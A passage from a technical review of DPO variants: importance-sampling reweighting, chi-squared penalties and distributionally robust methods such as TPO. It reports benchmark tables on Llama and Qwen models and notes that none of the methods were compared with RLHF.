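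$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

with a cap so that a few pairs can't dominate. Suppose that training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 5. The weight is then $e^{-3}$, so the pair counts for only 5% of its original loss. As more of the dataset's responses become unlikely, the weights shrink and training nearly stops by itself. The method can't supply information about responses that the dataset lacks, but it prevents the policy from training hard on pairs that no longer resemble its own writing.

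The team tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. With $\beta$ at 0.01, DPO and the version with a fine-tuning loss peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The reweighted policy stopped at a KL divergence of about 30, and neither it nor the chi-squared version declined. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the reweighted policy moved further from the reference model than the others and reached a higher win rate. Every method used the same pairs, so fixed data alone doesn't make the decline inevitable.

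The gains were smaller in dialogue and instruction following, where the team trained for a single pass.

| Test | DPO | DPO with fine-tuning loss | Chi-squared version | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, win rate against chosen responses | 71.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate against GPT-4 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.39 | 5.29 | 5.09 | 5.44 |

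DPO with a fine-tuning loss didn't beat plain DPO on any of these tests, in contrast to Liu and colleagues' results. The guarantees for the two pessimistic methods don't clearly apply here, because other models wrote many of the responses. The results may also differ because the models and settings were different.

### Preparing for a different distribution

Distributionally robust versions of DPO instead minimise the worst loss over a range of distributions near the training data, in the hope that the test distribution is among them. Among earlier versions, WDPO guards against shifts in the overall distribution of comparisons, and Dr.DPO guards against noisy pairs. *TPO* gives more weight to groups of examples with a high loss, shifts each prompt's representation in the direction that most worsens the policy's performance, and allows for a share $\rho$ of the labels to be wrong.

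The allowance for wrong labels gives the difference between the two implicit rewards a finite target:

$$\log \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The target is 4.6 if 1% of labels may be wrong ($\rho = 0.01$) and 2.9 if 5% may be. Plain DPO corresponds to $\rho = 0$, where the target is infinite.

The main experiment used simulated preferences about short texts that express emotions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 0.5B ranked unseen pairs correctly.

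| Change at test time | DPO | Dr.DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Mix of groups | 81.8% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Prompts | 83.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Preferences | 82.9% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| All three | 82.6% | 81.3% | 84.2% | 85.3% |

When words in the prompts were replaced with synonyms, TPO lost 1.5 points and DPO lost 3.7. But this is a far milder change than a new domain, and WDPO did almost as well as TPO without any specific protection for prompts. On Llama 3.2 1B, plain DPO was at least as accurate as both earlier robust versions of DPO under every change. The test measures only how the policy ranks responses, not what it writes.

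Tests on standard benchmarks are closer to practical use. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on its own responses with labels from a reward model, scored 77.5–79.6 on instruction following with TPO, depending on $\rho$, and 75.4 with DPO. Scores on knowledge questions barely changed.

The paper also flipped a share of the training labels, which tests the effect of noise more cleanly than removing doubtful pairs. Every method got worse as the share grew. When the flips were random, rDPO, a version of DPO designed for such errors, did best, and TPO generally beat plain DPO.

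### No comparison with RLHF

All five methods were tested on benchmarks outside their training data, mostly AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. These consist largely of general requests, much like UltraFeedback's. None of the tests involved training on one kind of text and evaluating on another, as the Reddit-to-news experiments did. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, except in PEPO's 34-billion-parameter run.

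These experiments used the starting models, DPO and other direct methods as baselines, but not PPO or GRPO. The results therefore show that a different loss can reduce DPO's decline, but not whether it closes the gap with RLHF. Repeated DPO guided by a reward model would also be a useful baseline, because it keeps DPO's loss but changes the responses used for training.

A fair comparison would also have to change the penalty in RLHF. Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak for both approaches, and prove that RLHF with a chi-squared penalty has a guarantee similar to that of their direct method. If researchers changed the penalty only in DPO and it then matched ordinary PPO, the better penalty might explain the result, and PPO might outperform DPO again with the same change.
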